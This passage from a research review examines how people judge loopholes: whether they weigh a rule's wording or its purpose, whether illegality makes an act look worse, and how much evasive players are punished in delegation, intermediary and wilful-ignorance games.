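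If Gray and colleagues are right, people who condemn an act will nearly always see a victim in it, so immorality and harm are nearly the same explanation of the shrinking gap. If Ditto and colleagues are right, researchers could look for acts that people condemn without seeing much harm. Some kinds of degradation might qualify. Suppose someone promises a relative not to do a particular disgusting thing in private, then does something equally disgusting that the promise didn't mention. If people judged him as harshly as someone who broke the promise, it would be hard to explain this by harm.

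The moral stories already included harm and degradation, but Parece and colleagues analysed them all together, so their results don't show whether the gap vanished for every kind of wrong or only for some. People may, for instance, tolerate a quibble over a rule about loyalty but not one over cruelty. The twelve moral stories covered five kinds of wrong, with only two or three stories for each, too few for firm conclusions about any one kind.

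People also disagree about which demands it is acceptable to evade through loopholes. Parece and colleagues suggest that whether someone accepts a loophole in a religious commandment could depend on how much that person values sanctity, but they warn against assuming that the devout always reject loopholes. They cite two Jewish movements, the Hasidim and the Misnagdim, which both saw themselves as devout but disagreed about whether a legalistic approach to scripture was legitimate. For some believers, finding the exact limits of a commandment may be a way of taking it seriously.

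Parece and colleagues propose replacing their two categories with a scale. One group would rate how morally wrong each story is, and another would judge the loophole in it. They predict that the more wrong the first group finds a story, the more harshly the second group will judge its loophole. This would remove the researchers' judgment from the sorting and show whether leniency fades gradually or drops away at some point. Most misbehaviour is probably worse than bouncing a ball indoors and less bad than stealing a neighbour's post, and the existing experiments don't measure how lenient people are towards loopholes in that range.

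## Do people blame the broken wording or the defeated purpose?

People lean towards a rule's wording when researchers ask whether someone broke it. The rule's purpose strongly influences whether they think someone deserves blame or a penalty, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the one experiment that compared the two kinds of breach over a parking ticket, more people would have ticketed the driver who broke only the rule's wording than the one who defeated only its purpose.

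The stories about Omar and Finn don't include anyone who breaks the wording of a request but respects its purpose. Research on rules and laws adds this fourth case to obeying, using a loophole and refusing. The table illustrates all four with Omar's ball, assuming his housemate wants quiet, and with an example that Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) discuss in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. In that example, John wants to keep his floor clean, so he hangs up a sign that says "no shoes allowed in the house".

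| Wording | Purpose | Omar | A visitor to John's house | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Served | Takes the ball outside | Walks in with clean bare feet | Compliance |
| Broken | Served | Bounces a silent foam ball in the kitchen | Tries on brand-new shoes indoors | Letter-only breach |
| Kept | Defeated | Bounces the ball in the living room | Walks in with muddy bare feet | Purpose-only breach |
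| Broken | Defeated | Keeps bouncing the ball in the kitchen | Walks in wearing dirty boots | Full breach |

Someone who exploits a loophole deliberately defeats a rule's purpose while obeying its wording. John's muddy visitor also defeated only the purpose, but she may not have looked at her feet. Most studies of rules don't say whether the person was exploiting the wording, so their cases in which only the purpose is defeated resemble loopholes but aren't always loopholes. Open refusal usually breaks both the wording and the purpose.

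### Tickets for drivers

In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) recruited adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In three of the five studies, each participant imagined being a driver in one of two situations and answered yes or no to three questions: whether the action was legal, whether it violated the intention of the law, and whether they should get a ticket. Garcia and colleagues call the last answer a measure of culpability, but it is a judgment of deserved punishment, not blame.

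| Story | Kind of breach | Illegal | Violated the law's intention | Should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | Letter only | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Driving at 87 mph where the limit is 55 | Full | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parking across the line, next to a wall | Letter only | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parking across the line, into another space | Full | 93% | 97% | 97% |
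| Disabled driver in a disabled space, no disabled plate | Letter only | 83% | 37% | 57% |
| Non-disabled driver in a disabled space, with the plate | Purpose only | 23% | 80% | 33% |

Purpose seems to decide people's judgments in the speeding stories, which 81 people read. But readers may just be excusing small breaches, since driving at 87 also breaks the wording by a much wider margin than driving at 57. Garcia and colleagues raised this objection and tried to address it with the parking stories, which 61 people read. In both versions, people saw a photograph of the same car parked across a painted line and read that the law was meant to prevent drivers from obstructing one another. Nearly twice as many people accepted a ticket when the car stuck out into another space.

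People are therefore much more willing to penalise a driver who broke the wording of a rule if he also defeated its purpose. Using a loophole is a different case, because the person keeps to the wording.

Only the disabled-parking stories, which 60 people read, include such a driver. The law at an invented university allows cars with a disabled licence plate to use disabled spaces. One driver is disabled but has borrowed a friend's car without the plate. The other isn't disabled but his car has the plate, so he can legally take a space meant for someone who needs it.

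Most participants recognised that the driver with the plate had defeated the law's purpose, and far fewer thought this of the disabled driver. Yet only 33% were inclined to ticket the driver with the plate, compared with 57% for the disabled driver. With 30 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Garcia and colleagues report a one-tailed p-value of .06, or about .12 if the test doesn't assume a direction. The experiment doesn't establish that wording outweighs purpose when people decide on penalties, but it doesn't support the opposite view either.

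Garcia and colleagues instead emphasise how participants' judgments differed from the law. Under the law, every disabled driver without the plate should get a ticket and no driver with the plate should. Yet 43% of participants excused the disabled driver, and 33% would have punished the driver with the plate. The researchers take this as evidence that people can find someone culpable even when he has kept to the letter of the law. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Of the 30 people who read about the driver with the plate, ten wanted him ticketed, but seven thought he had acted illegally, so as few as three may have wanted to ticket a driver they believed had obeyed the law.

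The other two studies are correlational. In one, 122 people judged a driver doing 80 mph in a 65 mph zone to get home before dark, a taxpayer who left out a $500 speaking fee, and an angler who caught eight trout where the limit was six. The more participants thought the offender had violated the law's intention, the more they favoured a ticket, whether they were judging themselves or someone else (correlations of .37 to .67). But all three offenders had also broken the law's wording.

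In the other study, 40 people judged a homeowner in Georgia who shot dead a 72-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease. Garcia and colleagues treat the homeowner as having kept to the wording of the state's "stand-your-ground" law. Participants again found him more culpable the more they thought he had violated the law's intention (a correlation of .60). But the news report they watched said only that the law might apply and that the district attorney was reviewing the case. Blame could also have shaped participants' views of the law's intention, since people who already blame the homeowner have a reason to deny that the law was meant for people like him.

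### Dogs, shoes and vehicles

Legal philosophers have long disputed whether a rule is its wording or its purpose. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart argued that a ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers ordinary cars, and that seeing this takes no moral reasoning. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He thought it obvious that the ban didn't cover the truck, because a rule makes sense only in light of its purpose.

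Struchiner and colleagues drew two competing predictions about ordinary people from the dispute between Hart and Fuller. If people think as Hart did, more of them should say a rule was violated when an act breaks only its wording than when an act defeats only its purpose. If they think as Fuller did, the reverse should be true.

In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one runs around and barks, because he doesn't want anyone to disturb his customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight later cases. In one, a woman brings in a dog so quiet that it looks like a teddy bear in her handbag. Volunteers thought this dog bothered other customers very little (2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7), but 90% said the woman had broken the rule. Only 27% thought a robot dog broke it, even though volunteers rated the robot almost as bothersome as a badly behaved real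 dog (4.6 compared with 4.9).

Forty-eight percent of the volunteers called bringing a guide dog a violation. They judged the guide dog much more leniently than the quiet dog, though they thought it bothered customers about as little. Wording and nuisance therefore can't explain the difference. The volunteers probably thought the guide dog's owner had a good reason to bring it.

The second study covered four rules, on shoes in the house, vehicles in the park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. Each of 200 volunteers read four stories, each with a different rule and a different kind of case. Volunteers had a 62% probability of calling a letter-only breach a violation and a 22% probability of calling a purpose-only breach one, as Hart's view predicts. The separate effects that Struchiner and colleagues report for wording and purpose imply probabilities of about 4% for compliance and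 93% for a full breach.

The stories may have exaggerated the influence of wording. Volunteers also rated how clearly each person had violated the wording and the purpose. Breaking the wording raised the wording rating by 3.64 points, but defeating the purpose raised the purpose rating by only 1.55, so the breaches of wording were more blatant. A visitor who left mud all over John's carpet might have seemed to violate the rule more clearly than one who merely came in with dirty feet.

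The volunteers were also mostly Brazilian, and many had legal training, but later research found the same tendency much more widely. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022), by an international team, covered 15 countries and included 5,794 people across all its studies. Participants generally relied more on a rule's letter than its spirit when deciding what violated it. The strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries because people's moral views of an act affected their judgments more in some than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral views altogether.

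Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a news article about the same research, describes one of the rules, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing any driver whose breath test shows a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used a mouthwash containing alcohol breaks only the wording, and a driver who has taken ecstasy defeats only the purpose. The ecstasy user isn't necessarily exploiting a loophole, but he would be if he had picked ecstasy because a breathalyser can't detect it. People might judge him more harshly if they knew he had picked it for that reason.

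Hannikainen also tested why people favour a rule's wording over its purpose. In a game for two players who couldn't communicate, an incentive to coordinate made players stick more closely to a rule's literal meaning. Two strangers may disagree about a rule's purpose, or about how bad it is to defeat that purpose, but they can expect each other to read the same words.

### How a question about blame changes the verdict

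In their first two studies, Struchiner and colleagues asked whether the person broke the rule alongside questions about its wording and purpose. They suspected that asking these together had changed the answers, so they gave each of 175 new volunteers only one kind of question, about four of 24 borderline cases. One group judged whether the person had broken the rule, another whether he had done what its words forbid, and a third whether he was morally to blame. In one case, a law forbids sending text messages while driving. Felipe dictates a message to his phone at the wheel and causes a serious accident.

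Across the 24 cases, judgments of rule-breaking correlated about as strongly with blame (.61) as with violation of the wording (.55). The correlation between blame and violation of the wording was only .28, which was not statistically significant. In a case about drinking and driving, the average rating out of 7 was 2.7 for violating the wording and 6.7 for blame. In a case about eating in class, these ratings were 6.2 and 1.8, respectively. The average rating for breaking the rule was 3.9 in both cases. These averages each come from only about ten people, but they suggest that people can strongly blame someone whose conduct the wording hardly covers and still doubt that he broke the rule.

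The fourth study used clear-cut cases again and had 364 participants. They all rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the person had broken the rule, and about half also rated whether he was morally blameworthy.

| Kind of breach | Agreement that he broke the rule, without the blame question | Agreement that he broke the rule, with the blame question |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 3.46 | 4.58 |
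| Purpose only | 3.54 | 3.45 |

When people were asked about blame, they became stricter about letter-only breaches, but their ratings of purpose-only breaches hardly changed. A researcher who asked about blame would therefore conclude that people are more than a point more lenient towards purpose-only breaches, while one who didn't would conclude that people treat the two kinds alike.

Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people expect two questions asked together to be about different things, so participants who have already given their view on blame would answer the question about the rule based only on its wording. This could explain why they became more likely to say that a visitor in clean new shoes had broken John's rule. But they should then also have become less likely to say that the visitor with muddy feet had broken it, and they didn't.

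Struchiner and colleagues also consider that people may think a rule is only its wording but are reluctant to say that a blameless person broke it, because that sounds like an accusation. When they can say separately that he isn't to blame, they feel free to admit the breach. This explanation is plausible for the visitor in new shoes, but the visitor with muddy feet poses the same difficulty as before. If people called him a rule-breaker only to express disapproval, they should have had no need to do so when they could answer a separate question about blame.

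*Judging facts, judging norms*, a paper on how people label data for machine learning, cites a classic study by Simon and Mahan, which found that jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated how likely it was that he had committed the act. In the paper's own experiments, though, asking people to judge violation rather than compliance made no significant difference.

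### Blame without a penalty

People can therefore blame a loophole user a good deal even when he escapes a formal penalty, because officials usually have to show which rule someone broke before they can punish him. In the disabled-parking story, 24 of the 30 people who imagined driving with the plate thought they had violated the law's intention, but only ten thought they should get a ticket. So at least 14 thought they had violated the law's intention but shouldn't be ticketed for it.

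Laws often leave such gaps for practical reasons. Garcia and colleagues point out that an officer can easily see whether a car displays a disabled permit but can't inspect every driver for a disability. The law therefore depends on the permit, so a driver who doesn't need the space can use it legally if the car displays one. A friend who hears about this can think less of him even if he broke no rule. Loopholes can also protect people from penalties much more serious than a parking ticket. Garcia and colleagues give the example of an angry spouse who smashes things at home without touching or threatening anyone, which they see as breaking the spirit of domestic violence laws but not the letter.

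People may also use another rule to punish someone they can't punish directly. Wylie (2023) found that people can use codified rules to enforce social ones because they want to punish behaviour that is technically allowed but disliked. For example, a landlord annoyed by a tenant who exploits a clause in the lease might start enforcing the rule about bicycles in the hallway.

In six studies with 2,541 participants, *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, found that people's moral views of a rule and of a person's character affected how they applied the rule to that person, and could lead them to go against its literal meaning. People who think a loophole user is sneaky may therefore say he broke the rule, even though he was careful to follow its wording.

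If most people said Omar hadn't broken his housemate's rule, we would learn how they read rules, but they might still think he had behaved badly.

### Does breaking the law make an act look worse?

If people condemn an act partly because it is illegal, loophole users have more to gain by staying within the law. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports four experiments in which Mane Kara-Yakoubian, Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker tested whether illegality affects moral judgment. The 1,053 participants, mostly students at a Canadian university, read about ten acts in invented countries, such as burning the national flag, hunting deer and abandoning a shopping cart. The stories described the same acts as either illegal or "not illegal". Participants rated an act as more wrong, and the person as less moral, when the act was illegal.

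This held when the person broke the law unintentionally, although participants were harshest on intentional law-breakers. It also held when the law came from a totalitarian government in which citizens had no say. In three of the four experiments, the effect was larger among participants who more strongly regarded respect for authority as a virtue.

If the same is true of loopholes, people should think better of someone who exploits a gap in a law than of someone who does the same thing in open breach of it. The result for unintentional breaches suggests that a breach makes an act look worse even without any defiance. A loophole user would avoid the condemnation that comes from the breach itself, even if everyone could see that he meant to defeat the law. Kara-Yakoubian doesn't give effect sizes in her account, so it isn't clear how much less condemnation he would face.

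A loophole user might gain less from staying within the law than the participants' ratings suggest, because a "not illegal" act isn't quite the same as a loophole. Kara-Yakoubian suggests that people may treat the law as evidence of what society or an authority finds acceptable. When participants learn that deer hunting is not illegal, they may conclude that people in that country don't mind it. They can't conclude this about the driver with the disabled plate, because the law shows that those spaces are for disabled people. If people condemn illegal acts because of what the law reveals about society's values, they have nearly the same reason to condemn a loophole, but if they dislike the breach itself, the loophole user avoids that dislike.

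An experiment could separate these explanations by describing the same act in three versions. In the first, no law deals with the act. In the second, a law clearly forbids it. In the third, a law meant to prevent it fails to cover it because of careless wording. If people rated the act almost as wrong in the third version as in the second, the law's purpose would explain most of their disapproval.

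The experiment on social norms complicates the prediction. Some participants learned that local people accepted the behaviour, and others that local people disapproved of it. Legality had the most influence when law and local opinion agreed, and no significant influence when they conflicted. Law and local opinion usually conflict over a loophole, because the wording allows something that people disapprove of. Keeping to the wording may therefore do little for the loophole user's reputation. But the result could also mean that breaking the law harms a person's reputation most when people already disapprove of the act, in which case keeping to the wording would help him a good deal. Kara-Yakoubian's account doesn't include the ratings needed to tell which interpretation is right.

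### Rule-breaking and trouble

Most of these studies compare different kinds of breach, and few involve a person openly refusing a request. But the loophole experiments compare a loophole with refusal, which breaks both the wording and the purpose. Anyone who gives some weight to both will therefore rate a loophole between obeying and refusing. People can care a lot about a rule's purpose and still expect a loophole to cause slightly less trouble than refusing.

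The two lines of research differ on how close a loophole comes to refusal. In Struchiner and colleagues' second study, about 4% of people saw a violation in compliance, 22% in a purpose-only breach and 93% in a full breach. This puts the purpose-only breach only a fifth of the way from compliance to full breach. When Parece and colleagues asked about trouble in harmless stories, the loophole was about four-fifths of the way from compliance to refusal. Garcia and colleagues' figures for tickets fall in between. A third of participants wanted a ticket for the driver with the disabled plate, compared with 88% and 97% for the full breaches in the other stories.

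These figures come from different stories, countries and scales, and the loopholes that Parece and colleagues used may have given the speaker part of what they wanted. The exact positions therefore mean little, but the contrast is large and makes sense. Omar did leave the kitchen, so many people would agree that he hadn't broken the rule, but they would still expect his housemate to be annoyed because the noise hasn't stopped.

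A request between housemates also differs from a public rule. Drivers and police officers have to apply the same law without consulting each other, so they have good reason to rely on its wording. Omar can ask his housemate what the problem is. If wording matters because it helps people coordinate, keeping to it should excuse Omar less than it would excuse a driver. But if Omar keeps bouncing the ball in the kitchen, he is defying a person standing in front of him, which someone who breaks a speed limit usually isn't. That may make refusal look worse and the loophole better by comparison.

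Researchers could test these ideas by using all four versions of Omar's story in one experiment. Some participants would read that his housemate had made the request in person, and others that a notice in a shared building forbade bouncing balls in the kitchen. Separate groups would judge whether Omar had broken the rule, how much he was to blame and how much trouble he would get into. If the existing results carry over, more people should say that Omar broke the rule when he bounces a silent foam ball in the kitchen than when he bounces a real one in the living room, but people should expect the real ball to get him into more trouble.

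## Do people punish evasive behaviour less when real money is at stake?

When money is at stake, people usually punish evasive behaviour less than open selfishness but more than fair behaviour. In the experiments described below that give figures, evasive players avoided between 31% and 86% of the extra punishment that openly selfish players received compared with fair ones. These experiments were laboratory games that tested behaviour similar to exploiting loopholes, but the players had no request or rule to misread. Instead, they could get a selfish result indirectly, for example by leaving the choice to someone else, acting through a third person, or declining to find out whether their choice would hurt anyone.

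Each of these kinds of evasion has something in common with a loophole. A player who lets someone else choose can truthfully say that he didn't make the unfair choice, just as Omar can say that he didn't bounce the ball in the kitchen, where it was forbidden. A player who acts through a third person does the same harm less directly. A player who avoids information gives himself an excuse, as a loophole user does by relying on the wording of a rule. But a loophole user acts himself and knows what will happen, while in some of these games the evasive player leaves the act to someone else or doesn't know what will result.

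All the games build on the dictator game, in which one player (the dictator) divides a sum of money and the others have to accept the result. The experimenters then let somebody reduce the dictator's earnings. People who give up their own money to do this are probably not just saying what they think the researchers want to hear.

### Leaving the unfair choice to someone else

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied delegation with students in Zurich. Each group had four players: a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. The dictator could split 20 points fairly, giving each player 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and the delegate and 1 to each receiver. He could also hand the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. The dictator and the delegate had the same incentive to choose the unfair split.

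The computer then picked one receiver, who could spend one point to take up to seven points from the other players, divided as the receiver liked. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time. Both receivers decided in advance what they would do in every possible situation, and their decisions counted if the computer picked them and that situation arose.

The table shows the average number of points receivers took from the dictator. Receivers took more for an openly unfair choice than for a fair one, and the last column, calculated from these averages, shows what share of that difference the dictator avoided by delegating.

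| Version of the game | Dictator chose the unfair split | Dictator delegated and the result was unfair | Dictator chose the fair split | Extra punishment escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating to a player | 4.27 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 73% |
| The same game, played for ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 86% |
| Delegating to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.18 | 37% |

When the dictator delegated to another player, receivers punished him far less than an openly unfair dictator but clearly more than a fair one. Most of the punishment went to the delegate, who lost 3.96 points on average. Receivers took about as much from the dictator and delegate together after delegation (5.27 points) as they did when the dictator was openly unfair (5.02 points), so delegation shifted most of the blame for the unfair split to the delegate without making receivers more forgiving.

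Receivers didn't become more suspicious with experience. Their punishment of delegating dictators showed no trend over ten rounds with changing groups. Meanwhile, dictators delegated more often, in 53% of cases in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

In the one-shot game, dictators who delegated earned 5.93 points on average after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Only 17% of dictators delegated when receivers couldn't punish anyone, but 56% did when receivers could. Milder punishment for the evasive option therefore tempted more dictators to use it, as the earlier calculation about Omar would predict.

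Bartling and Fischbacher point out that some firms openly sell the service of taking the blame for unpopular decisions. One American consultancy advertised temporary executives who would make these decisions for a company and then leave, so that the permanent managers could start without the staff resenting them.

To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each player's responsibility by how much their action raised the probability of the unfair result. In the one-shot game, that probability was 39% before the dictator acted, based on players' actual choices. Delegating raised it only to 40%, because most delegates chose fairly. A delegate who chose the unfair split then raised it to 100%. The dictator therefore contributed one percentage point of the 61-point rise, which makes him about 2% responsible.

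Receivers were harsher on the dictator than that. About 25% of the points they took from the two players came from the dictator. They may have overestimated how many delegates would be unfair, or minded that the dictator passed up the chance to guarantee a fair split. Still, Bartling and Fischbacher found that their measure explained differences in punishment better than measures based on outcomes, intentions or both.

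By this measure, a loophole user is fully responsible for the result. Nobody else makes a choice between Omar's decision to use the living room and the noise that follows. The version of the game with a die is closer to his situation, because nobody can blame a die. The dictator could let the die decide, knowing that it had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, receivers punished him more than twice as heavily as a dictator who had delegated to a person, but less than one who had chosen the unfair split himself.

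Even the reduction in punishment for using a die may overstate the reduction for using a loophole, because a dictator who accepts a 40% risk of an unfair split has done something less bad than choosing it outright. If receivers had treated him as openly unfair 40% of the time and as fair the rest of the time, they would have taken 1.96 points on average. They actually took 1.53, averaged over lucky and unlucky rolls, which is 22% less. The same calculation gives a 63% reduction for delegating to a person. Most of the benefit of delegation therefore remains after this adjustment, but most of it depends on having another person to blame.

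### Acting through an intermediary

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, removed both the gamble and the alternative culprit. In the design, as Bartling and Fischbacher describe it, a dictator could either share $10 with a poorer recipient or take up to $10 from an intermediary, who then had to share the $10 with the recipient but keep at least as much as the dictator had taken. A dictator who took the full $10 therefore left the intermediary with nothing to give the recipient. A fourth player watched every move and could punish only the dictator.

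The onlooker still punished a dictator who took all $10 through the intermediary less than one who simply kept it, even though the dictator knew the recipient would get nothing and the intermediary could not prevent it. Coffman found that dictators were punished less even when the intermediary was completely passive, although adding an intermediary left the poorest player with less and made the distribution less equal.

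This makes it the game most relevant to loopholes. In many of the loophole stories, the speaker gets part of what he asked for, so people could be rewarding partial obedience. In Coffman's game, the recipient was no better off when the dictator acted indirectly, so the dictator had done nothing to earn milder treatment. The onlooker seems to have punished him less just because more steps lay between his action and the harm.

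Coffman concludes that people's moral decisions depend less on an act's overall fairness than on the fairness of its direct consequences. A separate study of charitable giving found that rewards also fell when the act was less direct. Similarly, a person might get less thanks for doing a friend a favour through somebody else. If people give less credit for indirect good acts as well as less punishment for indirect bad ones, their leniency isn't a special tolerance for wrongdoers.

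Coffman's game is still not a full match for a loophole. Its intermediary separates the dictator from the recipient, but nothing similar separates Omar from his housemate when he bounces the ball in the living room instead of the kitchen. He causes the noise just as directly in either room. Omar can use the wording of the request to deflect blame, whereas the game had no wording to exploit.

Participants also played all four roles over four periods, as Coffman explains in an appendix, so some onlookers had already been dictators. That experience could have affected how lenient they were towards dictators in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why they were more lenient towards those who used an intermediary.

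### Choosing not to know

Wilful ignorance means deliberately avoiding information about the consequences of an action. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) studied it in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, using a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007.

In the original version, the dictator chooses between option A, which always pays him $6, and option B, which always pays him $5. In one situation, A leaves the receiver with $1 and B leaves him with $5, so the dictator has to give up a dollar to be fair. In the other, A leaves the receiver with $5 and B leaves him with $1, so the selfish choice is harmless. The two situations are equally likely, and the dictator can find out for free which one he is in before he chooses.

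Bartling and colleagues changed the amounts but kept the structure, and added an onlooker who could pay a small fee to reduce the dictator's earnings. *Virtue Preferences* (Konow, 2022), which proposes a theory of moral reward and punishment, reports how many punishment points onlookers assigned.

| Dictator's choice and its result | Dictator found out first | Dictator chose not to know |
|---|---|---|
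| Took the larger payment, and the receiver did badly | 16.25 | 11.42 |
| Took the larger payment, and the receiver did well | 2.67 | 8.00 |
| Took the smaller payment, and the receiver did well | 0.58 | 4.42 |
| Took the smaller payment, and the receiver did badly | 9.50 | 6.00 |

When the receiver did badly, a dictator who took the larger payment without looking received 30% fewer punishment points than one who took it after looking. A knowingly fair choice received 0.58 points, and not looking reduced the punishment above that baseline by 31%. As in the delegation game, onlookers punished evasion less than open selfishness but far more than fairness.

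When the larger payment turned out to be harmless, though, the dictator who had chosen not to know received three times as much punishment as the informed one. Onlookers apparently objected to his willingness to take the money without checking. *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013), the working-paper version of the same study, concludes that onlookers punish people for choosing ignorance whatever the outcome.

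On average across both situations, staying ignorant didn't reduce a selfish dictator's punishment. A dictator who always takes the larger payment can expect 9.71 punishment points if he never looks and 9.46 if he always looks, assuming the two situations are equally likely, as in the original game. Ignorance lowers his punishment when his choice hurts someone and raises it by about as much when it doesn't. The 31% reduction therefore applies only when the choice hurts someone, and doesn't show that onlookers approve of staying ignorant.

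Dictators use the strategy often anyway. Konow combined six studies of the game and found that 47% of dictators chose not to know. Of those, 89% took the larger payment. Among dictators who found out that the larger payment would hurt the receiver, 72% gave it up, about the same as the 69% in versions where everyone knew the consequences from the start. Being able to avoid knowing seems to let some people act selfishly who would have been fair if they had been told the consequences.

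Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, review a wider set of studies, most of them about blame rather than money. They find the same order. People blame the wilfully ignorant less than those who knowingly cause harm but more than those who had no idea. The review suggests three reasons for treating wilful ignorance more harshly than innocent ignorance:

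- People infer that someone who avoids information already suspects what it would reveal.
- They think he would have acted the same way if he had known. In one study, participants thought a chief executive was more likely to have launched a harmful product anyway if he had chosen not to learn about its effects.
- They infer that he doesn't care much about other people, or about his duty to inform himself.

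All three inferences are easier to make about a loophole user, because by definition he knows what the speaker wanted, and he has shown what he does with that knowledge. If wilfully ignorant people get milder treatment because they may not have known, a loophole user should not get it when everyone agrees that he understood. He may still get some leniency in everyday life, where observers can rarely be sure that he did.

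The review also suggests when people stop accepting an excuse. They blame a wilfully ignorant person less if the information would have been hard to get, because he then has a respectable reason for not looking. Someone who follows the wording of an instruction may likewise seem less sly if asking what it meant would have been difficult, but Omar could have asked his housemate in a few seconds.

### How large a discount could a loophole user expect?

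The reduction in punishment in these games depends heavily on how the player evaded blame. It was 73% for a dictator who could blame another person (86% when the game ran for ten rounds), 37% for one who used a die and 31% for one who chose not to know. In the harmless loophole stories, where participants only predicted someone's reaction, the loophole user avoided about a fifth of the extra trouble. The games don't show that people are less lenient when they have to pay to punish, because no experiment has compared ratings and payments for the same evasive act.

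The largest reduction in punishment is the least relevant to loopholes, because someone who uses a loophole normally has nobody else to blame. The other two figures are also too high, because both come from situations in which the evasive player was unlucky. After allowing for luck, using a die reduces punishment by 22% and ignorance doesn't reduce it. This evidence is consistent with a modest reduction for loopholes, perhaps about the size of the one in the stories, but also with no reduction. Coffman's result is the best reason to expect some reduction even when the selfish person knows exactly what will happen and nobody else chooses the outcome.

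A loophole user may also get credit for not doing something worse. Konow tested a related idea with money. In his experiment, one player started with 15 points and another with 5. In one version, the first player could give the second up to 5 points but not take any, and in another he could also take up to 5. A spectator, who could not keep any points, then divided another 40 between them.

In an experiment with 191 spectators, all living in the United States, spectators awarded points to a player who had transferred nothing. They awarded him 7.82 points on average when he could have given but not taken, and 13.08 when he could have done either. An award of 15 would have left both players with the same total. Spectators penalised him much less for the same action when he had passed up a chance to do something worse.

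People might likewise judge a loophole more leniently when the person using it passed up a worse option, though the delegation game gives this idea little support. Omar could have gone on bouncing the ball in front of his housemate, so moving to the living room may look like a small concession. A child who could only obey or quibble might get less credit for quibbling, because she hadn't held back from anything worse. When Bartling and Fischbacher removed the dictator's option to choose the unfair split himself, delegating became the most selfish thing he could do. Receivers then took 1.53 points from him after an unfair result, compared with 1.31 when he had that option. Chance could easily explain so small a difference.

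Legal tax avoidance shows how these influences can combine outside the laboratory. A taxpayer who uses a gap in the law may cost the public as much as one who illegally hides his income. The avoider may have hired an adviser to find the gap, signed the forms without reading them and moved the money through a company. The games suggest that each of these steps could soften people's reaction, and that some of their anger would go to the adviser. The avoider has also broken no law, and Kara-Yakoubian's participants judged the same act less wrong when it was legal.

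Other features of tax avoidance could make people harsher. The sums are much larger than in the games, a tax scheme may run for years, and the adviser does what the taxpayer pays him to do. In the delegation game, the dictator couldn't tell the delegate what to do, but an onlooker who knows that the taxpayer ordered the scheme has little reason to treat the adviser as the one who chose it.

### Are victims less forgiving than onlookers?

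The largest reduction in punishment came from receivers in the delegation game, who were the victims of the unfair split. The smaller reduction, for wilful ignorance, came from onlookers, who had lost nothing. One might expect the opposite, because victims bear the loss however the other person arranged it.

The games differ in too many ways for this to show that victims are more forgiving. Receivers in the delegation game could punish the delegate instead, while onlookers in the ignorance game had no one else to punish. Victims punished much more heavily when the dictator used a die, and their discount of 37% was close to the onlookers' 31%. On these figures, having someone else to punish matters more than being the victim.

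Victims can also be lenient about a hard bargain when the method seems less personal. In an experiment in *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors* (Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder, 2017), a powerful buyer could either dictate a price to one of two sellers or make them compete in an auction. Sellers punished a low price significantly less when it came from an auction than when the buyer dictated the same terms. Although the buyer had chosen to hold the auction, a seller who bid low had helped set the price and may have felt less entitled to complain.

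But an attempt to deflect blame can backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell receivers how the decision maker had divided the money. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news. A victim may therefore tolerate an indirect decision but resent how someone presents it.

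A loophole user often has to explain his decision to the victim too. Omar's housemate will probably come into the living room and ask what he is doing. If Omar answers that this isn't the kitchen, he may lose whatever he gained by moving, because his housemate will be angry about the impertinent answer as well as the noise. The short stories usually end before this conversation.

Some people would rather not know whether they have been treated unfairly. In *Deliberately ignoring unfairness*, Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues studied a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In their version, the second player could avoid learning whether the offer was unfair. Of the 1,370 participants, 53% chose not to know.

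Rejecting an unfair offer costs the victim money, so ignorance may have protected these players from an urge to reject that they expected to regret. A loophole could similarly make it easier for a victim not to retaliate. A housemate who doesn't want an argument can tell himself that Omar misunderstood, but he can't do that if Omar openly refuses. Victims may therefore be lenient towards loopholes partly because they want to avoid a fight. Onlookers don't have to go on living with Omar, but they also have less reason to spend money punishing him.

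None of these experiments let people pay to punish someone for using a true loophole, but one based on the tax example could. Four players would earn money and owe part of their income to a shared fund. The instructions would say that the tax was meant to apply equally to all income, but the rule itself would mention only "wages". One player could pay what he owed, openly withhold it, or keep the same amount by calling his wages a "bonus". The other three players and an outside onlooker could then each pay to reduce his earnings.

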